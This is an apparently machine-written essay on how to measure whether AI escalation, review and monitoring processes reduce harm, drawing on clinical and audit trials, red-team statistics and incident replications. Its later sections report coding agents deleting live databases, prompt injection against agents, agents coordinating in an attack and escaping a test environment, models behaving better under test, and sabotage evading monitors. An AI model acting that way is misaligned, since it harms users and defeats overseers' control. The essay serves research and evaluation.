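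*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) is the closest thing to a second test. It found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no effect among adults. The teenage result fits the idea that patients stop confiding, but it isn't obvious why the prospect of a report would deter teenagers from confiding and not adults. The study also has the same author as the first and relies on the same laws.

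The evidence justifies treating a harmful effect as a real possibility, but it is too weak to establish that the duty increased homicides, let alone by 5%.

### Duties on AI companies to report threats

Edwards's study gives regulators a reason to ask how a reporting duty would affect people who are never reported, such as a ChatGPT user who stops disclosing his plans.

Edwards's study does not show that requiring AI companies to report threats would increase violence. The harm in his account comes from lost treatment, and chatbots may not provide much treatment. Some users who leave might even lose help with an attack. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality to their patients, whereas many chatbot users have probably never read a referral policy, so fewer of them may be deterred. But a worried user can switch to another chatbot in a minute. It is hard to say which of these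 differences matters most.

The study also provides little evidence on whether companies should be required to report or only permitted to, which is roughly the difference between EU law and the law in the United States and Canada. Edwards recommends replacing mandatory duties with discretionary ones, but his interval for discretionary laws runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 11%, so they could be as harmful as mandatory duties or much better.

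Repeating the homicide comparison for chatbot laws would probably fail even with better methods. Edwards had 23 years of data and could barely distinguish a 5% rise in homicides from no change, and attacks by chatbot users almost certainly make up far less than 5% of homicides. Researchers could instead study whether users stop disclosing violent thoughts. OpenAI could track how often users mention such thoughts in the months before and after its police referrals become news, and compare this with how often they mention sadness or loneliness, which would not lead to a police report. If mentions of violence fell suddenly and the others did not fall, users would probably be withholding their violent thoughts.

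## Randomised trials of escalation and review

Edwards could estimate the effect of the duty to warn only by assuming that homicide would otherwise have followed the same trend in states with and without the duty. A *randomised trial* does not need this assumption, because chance decides who or what receives the process. There appears to be no published trial of an escalation process on a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The nearest evidence comes from a mental health app, a suicide prevention website, hospitals, and factories and other workplaces.

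### What chance assignment removes and what it leaves

Suppose a chatbot offers every flagged user a call with a counsellor. Of those who accept, 1% later attempt suicide, compared with 3% of those who decline. The calls may have prevented attempts, or the people who accepted may have been safer to begin with because they already wanted help:

> Observed difference = effect of the call + (risk that accepters would have had without it − risk of decliners)

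The term in brackets is selection. If the company instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the offer, the group that gets it has the same risk, on average, as the group that doesn't. This holds for causes that nobody thought to measure as well as for obvious ones like age. Chance can still put more high-risk people in one group, but the confidence interval allows for that.

The company should use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Leaving out the people who ignored the offer would reintroduce selection bias.

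Randomisation also doesn't prevent problems that arise after users are assigned to groups. If only 40% of each group answers the follow-up survey, the people who answer in one group may differ from those who answer in the other. The process can also affect the comparison group, as when a reviewer trained for the trial passes on tips to a colleague who wasn't. People judging the outcomes may lean towards the expected answer if they know which group a user was in. Even the results of a perfectly run trial may not apply to other people, software or staff.

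### Crisis referrals on Koko

The closest thing to a trial of chatbot escalation took place on Koko, whose users post about stressful situations and help each other see them differently. Jaroszewski, Morris (a co-founder of Koko) and Nock randomised 39,450 people as they signed up in August and September 2017, and reported the trial in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019). Software screened users' posts, and three human moderators checked the uncertain cases. The system classed 1,580 of the users as possibly in crisis.

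Koko showed all 1,580 participants a list of crisis services. The control group then continued using the app as usual. Koko asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and only about a fifth answered "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of reasons for their reluctance and read a short reply. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, would learn that fewer than 1% of calls to a crisis line lead to one.

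Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. The 95% interval for the relative increase is 3% to 46%.

Dropout is the main weakness. Only 652 people (41%) answered, although the share was nearly the same in both groups. Jaroszewski and colleagues also counted everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service, which gives 20.5% in the treatment group and 16.1% in the control group. (The paper prints a ratio of 1.20 for these two figures, but dividing them gives 1.27.) Neither calculation shows what the people who didn't answer actually did. If 30% of them in the treatment group and 37% in the control group had used a service, the effect would disappear. A gap like that is possible, though nothing suggests it occurred.

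The outcome also relies on what users told the app. Koko had just tried to persuade the treatment group to use a crisis service, so some of them may have reported using one out of politeness. The statistical analysis plan is dated almost a year after recruitment ended (Jaroszewski, 2018), so it offers little protection against choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

A trial in the Netherlands did not rely on memory. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested Koko's idea on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. They randomised 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message that addressed this reason, with quotations from counsellors and a past help-seeker, and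 the other half read general advice. At the end, each person could press a button marked "exit" or "helpline".

Of those who got that far, 33.1% pressed the helpline button after the tailored message and 35.7% after the general advice. Chance could explain the difference, but the result is fairly informative because its interval allows for a rise to only about 40%. The trial's protocol, which Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) published after recruitment had ended, set the sample size to detect an increase as large as Koko's, from 39% to 49%.

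People who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later. A company that measured only intentions would have called the message a success, even though it failed when measured by clicks. The intentions may have been sincere, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether people acted on them. Dropout was again high, at 37%, and somewhat higher in the tailored group.

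The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back, whereas at Koko only the treatment group answered similar questions. If being asked prompts people to seek help, the question would have increased the effect measured at Koko but not the difference between the Dutch groups. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their question may have had its own effect, and they found no sign that people who explored more of the replies were more likely to use a service.

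Both outcomes are surrogates. They concern whether the person contacts a crisis service, a step between the flag and an averted suicide attempt that the four chatbot evaluations did not measure. Neither trial followed people long enough to count suicide attempts.

### Emergency teams in Australian hospitals

A medical emergency team is a doctor and at least one nurse, usually from intensive care or the emergency department, who come to a ward when a patient starts to deteriorate. Ward staff call the team when, for example, a patient's pulse or breathing rate crosses a set limit, or when they are seriously worried about the patient. This is nearly the same kind of escalation process as a chatbot company's, but it uses vital signs instead of messages.

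The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Randomising patients within a hospital would have made little sense, because nurses who had learned the calling criteria could not set that knowledge aside when treating control patients. The trial had two months of baseline measurement, four months of training and six months with the teams in operation.

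| Events per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without teams | Hospitals with teams |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Any of these three harms (the main outcome) | 5.86 | 5.31 |

The MERIT trial measured harm directly. Calls to the teams nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain every difference in harm. Measuring only the teams' activity would have made them look much more effective.

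A before-and-after comparison would also have misled people, because cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in the hospitals without teams as well. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that, across all 23 hospitals, cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions and unexpected deaths from 1.63 to 1.11, both falls of around 30%.

*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) shows this even more clearly by giving figures for each hospital. The main outcome fell from 15.4 to 5.9 per 1,000 at one hospital with a team, but it also fell by more than half, from 6.0 to 2.7, at one without. Several earlier studies in favour of the teams had compared a single hospital with its own past, and the first hospital's results would have looked impressive in such a study.

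One explanation for the disappointing result is contamination, because the control hospitals already had an informal version of the process. They all had cardiac arrest teams, which are supposed to come when a patient's heart has stopped, but staff often called them earlier. The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that about half of the calls in control hospitals were not linked to an arrest or an unexpected death, compared with more than 80% in hospitals with the new teams.

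But contamination probably doesn't explain the whole result. Hospitals with the new teams still made about 7 early calls per 1,000 admissions (80% of 8.7), over four times as many as the other hospitals, which made about 1.6 (half of 3.1).

Poor use of the teams may matter more. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. AHRQ PSNet's *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2010) points out that they also failed to call it for most patients who went on to have a cardiac arrest. A hospital studied in *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* spent 12 months preparing instead of four, and its team received 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. Deaths fell there, but the study had no randomised control group, so the checklist argument about proper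 use arises again.

Chen and colleagues found that among hospitals with teams, those with the worst baseline improved the most, and suggested that teams may do more good where care is worse. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, especially with a baseline of only two months. The control hospitals showed the pattern for cardiac arrests but not for unplanned intensive care admissions, so the admissions result gives the suggestion some support.

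MERIT shows that ordering hospitals to set up teams, with four months of training, did not produce a large reduction in harm within six months. Rates varied so much between hospitals that the trial could easily have missed a modest reduction. The observed 9% fall in the main outcome would be worthwhile if it were real.

### The CONCERN early-warning system

In MERIT, a nurse had to decide to call the team. CONCERN, an early-warning system developed at Columbia University and partner institutions, instead uses records of nurses' routine work. A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and at unusual times. The software detects these patterns and calculates an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

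Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports the main results of a year-long trial that randomised 74 hospital units, rather than whole hospitals, in two health systems. About half of the 60,893 hospital stays were in units that used the AI tool. Patients there had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis.

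Mortality measures the harm directly, and an assessor's hopes cannot bias it. The sepsis figure is less secure because diagnosis involves judgement and staff knew which units had the scores. Doctors who worked in both kinds of unit could have carried habits from one to the other, but that would normally make the effect look smaller.

Unexpected intensive care transfers moved in the other direction and were about 25% more common with the system in the published results. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had counted such transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Perhaps staff noticed trouble sooner and moved patients while there was still time to help. This possibility raises a doubt about MERIT, whose main outcome consisted mostly of unplanned intensive care admissions. A team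 that saved lives by sending patients to intensive care could have appeared ineffective on that measure, although deaths in MERIT did not clearly fall either.

A one-third reduction in deaths is remarkably large for an intervention that displays a score on a screen. The number of hospital stays makes the result look more precise than it is, because the trial randomised only 74 units, and patients in the same unit share staff and routines. A second trial in other hospitals would be the best check. If the result holds up, the most likely reason it was better than MERIT's is that nobody had to remember to raise the alarm.

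### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Two trials outside medicine tested review by outsiders. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomise 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half kept the old system. For the other half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys to catch false readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

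Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The choice of outcome was crucial because honest auditors report more pollution. If the researchers had relied on the audit reports, the reform would have looked harmful. They instead used their own measurements of chimney emissions, which are still a surrogate for harm to people's health, but a much closer one.

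The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed. AI developers that choose and pay their own outside evaluators have an arrangement similar to the one in Gujarat before the reform. Nobody has tested whether central assignment and payment would change what those evaluators report.

### Safety inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so comparing injuries before and after a visit would be distorted by regression to the mean. In some high-hazard industries, however, California's regulator also inspected workplaces chosen at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

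Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. It measured harm, but it relied on workers' compensation claims, and an inspection might change how readily people file a claim as well as how often they get hurt.

The reviewers in Gujarat and California were backed by regulators who could impose penalties, so plants and employers had a reason to change. The Dutch website could only offer different words, and MERIT depended on busy ward staff to start the process. This pattern suggests that a review has more effect when it automatically leads to a consequence. But this is an after-the-fact explanation based on a handful of trials in very different settings, so it should be tested separately before anyone bases policy on it.

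### How far a result carries

A trial supports a claim about the comparison it made, and people easily stretch it. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, a review of suicide prevention for family doctors, cites the Koko trial. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care for Differing Levels of Behavioral Health* says that "use of the app" led to a 23% increase in engagement with crisis services. But both groups used the app. What the trial supports is narrower:

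In 2017, Koko's system flagged some users and showed them a list of crisis services, either alone or with a question and short reassurances. Among users who answered a follow-up question, these additions increased the share who said they had used a crisis service within hours.

The result might not hold if any detail in that sentence changed. A company that wanted to use it to defend a crisis banner on a general chatbot would need separate evidence about the banner, its own users, and whether using a crisis line prevents deaths.

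In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that regulation require institutions to state the exact claim they rely on, attach the evidence and say where the claim stops applying. If the evidence fell short, an institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. The paper mainly concerns systems that draw conclusions about people, such as whether a job applicant is diligent. It gives the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Good accuracy supports using the software for detection, but using it to decide on referrals in a particular clinic takes further evidence. Similarly, evidence that software can spot suicidal messages is not enough to support a process that decides what to do about them.

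*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific combination of people, task and AI system. Its 33 guidelines cover trials of human performance, such as those testing whether people do a job better with an AI model than without one. Only part of this advice applies to trials of escalation processes, which measure whether people come to less harm.

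Developers may update an AI model during a trial, so researchers should hold the version fixed or at least record it. They should choose the unit of randomisation based on how effects spread between people. They should also check whether the control group is informally using the process being tested, as happened in the control hospitals of the MERIT trial.

The standard of proof is harder to carry over. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for a new causal claim, meaning that chance alone should produce a result at least as extreme in no more than one trial in 200. Koko's main result, with a p-value of 0.02, would not meet that threshold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers trials of whether AI helps people do harm, and treats missing a real danger as worse than a false alarm. It recommends the usual threshold of 0.05, with a trial large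 enough to detect 95% of effects that matter.

An escalation process can call for strong or weaker evidence, depending on the decision. A company should have strong evidence of benefit before it imposes police visits on thousands of users. Weaker evidence that a new crisis message makes some people worse ought to be enough to pause it. Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against reading "no significant difference" as proof of no difference. To claim that two processes are equally safe, researchers should set the largest difference they would tolerate in advance and show that the confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit.

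### Choosing what to randomise

An AI company could randomise several things, and its choice determines which effects the trial can detect.

| Unit | A comparison it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Two crisis messages | Cannot show the effect of a policy that everyone has heard about |
| Flagged case | Immediate referral or a second opinion first | The same user may land in both groups on different days |
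| Reviewer | New training or the old training | Reviewers are few and share advice |
| Region | A publicised policy of calling the police or the previous policy | Regions are few and differ a great deal |
| Starting date | Early or late introduction of a process | The comparison ends once everyone has the process |

A trial that randomises users would probably miss the effect on people who stop confiding in chatbots, because both groups read the same news about police referrals and become equally guarded. Only a trial that publicised different policies in different regions could compare what people disclose, and a company would need many regions to get a clear answer. The Koko trial has the same limitation. Its groups had identical experiences until the flag, which made the comparison fair but also means the trial provides no evidence about people who never posted.

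To test a crisis referral, the company should randomise users when the software first flags them and keep each person in the same group from then on. One group could see a helpline number, as now, and the other could get an offer to connect them to a counsellor within the chat. The crisis service could count contacts from each group through separate links instead of relying on users' memories. With users' consent, interviewers who don't know which group each person was in could ask about suicide attempts some months later. This trial would measure outcomes closer to actual harm than Koko's did, but suicide attempts are so rare that only a very large trial could detect a difference in them.

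A trial of parental alerts should randomise by family, because siblings share parents and an alert about one child will change how the parents treat the other. Researchers could randomly assign parents to get either the current alert or the same alert with a call from a counsellor who explains what to say. They should interview the teenagers confidentially as well as the parents, because a parent may report that things have calmed down when the child has just opened a second account.

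In a trial of reviews of agent actions, it is best to randomise whole tasks. Randomising individual commands would mix up the groups, because an agent that can't run one command may try another to reach the same result. For example, a company could give its coding agents 2,000 maintenance tasks on copies of real databases. An engineer would have to approve risky commands in a randomly chosen third of the tasks, a second model would check them in another third, and the rest would have no check. Engineers who don't know which group each task was in would then assess the damage to each copy and the time lost when checks blocked harmless commands.

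Of the three cases, only this one can include a group with no process at all without much difficulty, since nobody depends on the copies. However, the trial is less realistic, because an agent may behave differently on a copy and the tasks may be easier than real ones. For stand-in tasks in their own field, Vaccaro and colleagues propose showing that results on one task predict results on similar ones before extending them to the task that matters.

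### When withholding a process is wrong

A trial might put someone in danger in the control group, and sometimes that is reason enough not to run it. If a ChatGPT user names a victim and a date, staff have every reason to act, and no researcher should randomise whether they do. Withholding the process is also wrong when people have been promised it. For example, a parent who linked accounts to receive alerts may be watching less closely because of them. The law can also rule out withholding, as the EU's reporting duty does for large platforms.

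The objection that a trial is unfair to its control group is weaker when nobody knows whether the process helps. In the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats, for example, patients on placebo were more likely to live. A user whose case is borderline may likewise be worse off if armed police visit. Cases on which experienced reviewers disagree are sensible ones to randomise, because the uncertainty is real and the company has to set its threshold somewhere among them.

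Comparing two active versions of a process avoids most of the remaining difficulty. Everyone in the Koko trial saw the crisis services, and users who said they were very likely to try them went on without further questions, because Jaroszewski and colleagues thought it unethical to delay them. The Dutch trial sent people who were likely to contact the helpline straight to its contact details. British hospitals must already have a policy for escalating care when a patient's warning score is high, so Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned to compare electronic scoring with paper scoring without changing the policy.

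A trial that compares two versions of a process can show which works better, but not whether either reduces harm. If two crisis messages do equally well, they may both prevent suicide attempts or both do nothing. Still, a company usually needs to know which version is better, because it already has a process and is considering changing it.

A staggered start can test a process against having no process, without permanently denying it to anyone. Suppose a company has enough trained reviewers to start in two of its 12 regions each month. Ten regions have to wait anyway, and choosing the order at random is at least as fair as starting with the largest market. Each month, the company compares the regions that have started with those still waiting. A new model released everywhere at once affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

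In a staggered trial, no comparison group remains once the last region starts, so slow effects are hard to see. The waiting period can also be too short. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol*, a staggered study in four British hospitals, covered 12,802 admissions, but only 1,084 of them came from the period with paper charts. Its main outcome was how soon staff checked a patient again after a high score, a surrogate outcome.

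Consent is the least settled part. Visitors to the Dutch website read an information page and agreed to take part. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, but many probably hadn't read that part. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about experiments on an app they turn to in distress. Asking for consent during a crisis is not much better. A company could instead ask all its users in advance, at a calm moment, and leave out those who refuse. It should also let an independent committee see the results as they come in and stop the trial if either version is doing harm.

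## Harms too rare for a trial to detect

A trial of crisis messages can count clicks on a helpline within weeks. Suicide attempts are much rarer, and attacks are rarer still, so a trial that counted those could miss a real benefit because too few people came to harm in either group. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When a trial compares two proportions, they can calculate the necessary size in advance:

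> People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who suffer the harm without the process, and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the process. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose a process prevents a tenth of the harm. If 2% of people would otherwise suffer it, a trial has to detect a drop from 2% to 1.8%, which takes about 73,000 people per group. If only 0.02% would otherwise suffer it, the trial needs about 7.5 million per group.

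In both trials, a 10% reduction can be distinguished from chance only if roughly 1,500 people in the comparison group are harmed. If the process halved the harm, about 47 cases in that group would be enough, which would require 235,000 people per group at the lower rate.

### What the largest services could detect

ChatGPT has enough users for some of these trials. By NPR's calculation, over 1.35 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If 2% of these users went on to attempt suicide within some months (an invented figure), OpenAI could find the 146,000 participants it needed in days. Following them up would be much harder. If only 41% answered a later survey, as on Koko, OpenAI would have to enrol about 356,000 people. At a rate of 0.02%, the trial would need 15 million people, 11 times the number who show these signs in a week, and many of the same people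 presumably show them in more than one week.

Even ChatGPT has too few users for a trial to detect an effect on mass violence in a useful amount of time. If its users committed ten mass attacks a year worldwide, and OpenAI randomly assigned half of all users to a new referral process, the comparison group would commit about five attacks a year. The trial would then need around 300 years to detect a 10% reduction and more than nine years to detect a halving. Even in nine years, OpenAI would replace its models and procedures many times.

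The formula doesn't work for a catastrophic AI failure, such as a model helping someone release a pathogen that kills millions, because nothing like it has happened and nobody knows the rate that a process is supposed to reduce. Such a failure would also kill people in both groups of a trial, so comparing the groups would not show whether the process reduced the risk.

### What zero incidents shows

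Companies can often report truthfully that a disaster has never happened under their current process. How reassuring this is depends on how many chances the disaster had. If each trial has a probability p of ending in harm, the probability of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

When a harm never occurs in a trial, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a likely upper limit on its true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised in a 1983 medical journal article. If a company's coding agents complete 3,000 test tasks without deleting a database, the true rate of deletions is probably below 1 in 1,000. But a company that runs a million tasks a month could still see up to 1,000 deletions in that time.

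The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Test sets often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With 25 variants of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

### What a clean red-team result proves

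Before releasing a model, developers usually have it *red-teamed*, which means that testers try to make it produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far the result should change someone's mind about the model. The calculation compares two hypotheses. On one, the model is dangerous and produces harm at rate p_u. On the other, it is acceptable and does so at a lower rate, p_s. After n independent prompts with no harmful reply, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by:

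> [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

After exactly one harmful reply in n prompts, the multiplier is:

> (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

Kaur mostly assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one, and uses the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If you start out 50% confident that a model is dangerous, the formulas give these results:

| Failure rate if dangerous, and if acceptable | Confidence that it is dangerous after no failures | After one failure |
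|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

Seeing no failures in a trial is strong evidence if failures were expected to be common, but tells you almost nothing if they were expected to be rare. For the rarest failures in the table, seeing one changes your confidence by 16 percentage points, while seeing none changes it by less than one.

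Kaur correctly stresses that above a rate of about 0.13%, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety, since a dangerous model would have failed more often. In the first row, a dangerous model would average about five failures. A reproduced failure also settles whether the model can produce the harmful reply at all, which no number of clean results can do.

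The rarer the failure, the more prompts a test needs. To cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of ten, a developer needs 458 prompts without a failure if a dangerous model fails 1% of the time, about 46,000 if it fails 0.01% of the time, and about 460,000 if it fails 0.001% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. After 299 prompts without a failure, a developer can say that a model's failure rate is probably below 1%, but showing that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate takes about 4,670 prompts for each model.

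Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To measure the team's success rate against dangerous models, a developer has to test the team on a model it knows to be dangerous, and Kaur writes that almost no developers report doing so.

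The formulas apply only to the test itself. To extend a clean result to real use, a developer must assume that the test prompts resemble what people will send and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real queries and found little resemblance. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks.

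A company could apply the same arithmetic to an escalation process by planting, among real conversations, 300 invented ones that ought to reach the police team. If the process caught all 300, the miss rate for conversations like those would probably be below 1%. The company still wouldn't know whether the invented conversations resemble a real attacker's, and catching a conversation is only a surrogate for preventing an attack.

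### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than harms, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. Suppose a company's coding agents delete a customer's database twice a year, and 400 times a year an agent tries to delete one but lacks permission. If a new review process halved both numbers, the company would notice the drop in failed attempts within months but would need decades to notice the drop in deletions.

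Using near misses to estimate the effect on real harm also assumes that the process prevents about the same share of both. This would be false if the two had different causes. For example, most real deletions might come from agents that do have permission but mistake one database for another.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a mismatch. It collected 253 public reports of incidents involving AI agents. In 89 of them, researchers had demonstrated an attack on a commercial product, and 76 of these attacks were prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. A demonstration isn't quite a near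 miss, since researchers set out to produce it, and public reports are not a random sample of incidents. But a company that judged its safeguards by the number of successful demonstrations would mostly have been measuring its exposure to prompt injection, which accounted for few of the reported harms.

A company could test whether near misses are a good proxy for real incidents by comparing the causes of the two and checking whether the teams with the most near misses also have the most real incidents. It should count near misses from system logs, because a campaign encouraging staff to report them will raise the number of reports even if the danger is falling.

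### Simulated settings and replicated incidents

An experimenter can also make a rare harm common by creating the dangerous situation on purpose, for example by putting an unprotected customer database in every test of a coding agent. This works better for studying how agents behave than how people do, because a copy of a database can stand in for the real one, but no simulation can show whether a user who gets a crisis message goes on to attempt suicide.

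Wang and colleagues applied the idea to real incidents with a system called ROGUE-AI. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. ROGUE-AI built an offline copy of the situation and a control that differed only in using a temporary database for the tests. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

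The estimate is a difference between two probabilities, both of which the experimenter controls:

> Effect of the hazard = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without it)

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in them. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This is good evidence that the hazards matter.

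The headline result, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, needs more caution because it includes 39 replications that worked only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers had revised them. The five current models caused the harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replications (53%), and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32.

ROGUE-AI also tested an escalation process in which a simulated user had to confirm an agent's actions. No harm occurred in 135 sessions, 27 for each model. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at about 2%, although the sessions repeated a small number of incidents and so contain less information than 135 independent trials. One model completed a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). The simulated user was also a much better reviewer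 than most companies could hire, because it approved only actions that the task called for. A person with 12 seconds per case, like some of Gaggle's moderators, would wrongly approve more actions.

Applying such results to real harm assumes that agents behave in the copy as they would in the real product, and that future incidents will resemble the reported ones. Wang and colleagues checked the first assumption by running ten replications in two commercial coding products. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the researchers' own setup. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the harm in the products came from a single replication.

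Another AI model also rebuilt 11 of the incidents without access to the first versions. Harm was about as common in the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) as in the old (11 of 33), but the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. The average across many replications therefore seems more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

A better test would be to use the replications to predict real incidents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions in the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. If it also caused fewer real incidents per million tasks, developers would have reason to trust the replications.

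Replication is least useful for the most dangerous events. No one can replicate a catastrophe that has never happened, and some real incidents can be replicated only in part. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. ROGUE-AI could rebuild only the beginning, when agents with an impossible task started to ask one another for help. In the replication, 11 of 70 agents asked for help on a shared message board when their settings listed one, and none of 70 did when the settings listed a read-only site instead. The later escape from the test environment depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which an offline copy could not include.

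### The case for safety cases

A safety case is the usual approach to disasters too severe to study by letting them happen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers: a claim, such as that a model cannot do a certain kind of damage; evidence, such as test results; and an argument that connects the two. An escalation process can be part of the argument, for instance if the developer claims that an engineer will stop an agent before it does serious damage.

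The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. Without one, critics have to show that a system is dangerous, and they may be unable to prove conclusively that it can cause a catastrophe until it does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries already work this way, and nobody has run a randomised trial of reactor containment.

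A safety case can also support a much stronger claim than any single test. Suppose tests suggest that an AI agent attempts to sabotage its developer's systems in at most 1 in 100 tasks, that a monitor misses at most 1 in 100 attempts, and that containment fails to stop at most 1 in 100 of those the monitor misses. Multiplying these rates gives at most one successful act of sabotage per million tasks. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million tasks without successful sabotage to show this directly, but about 300 trials without a failure could support each of the three rates.

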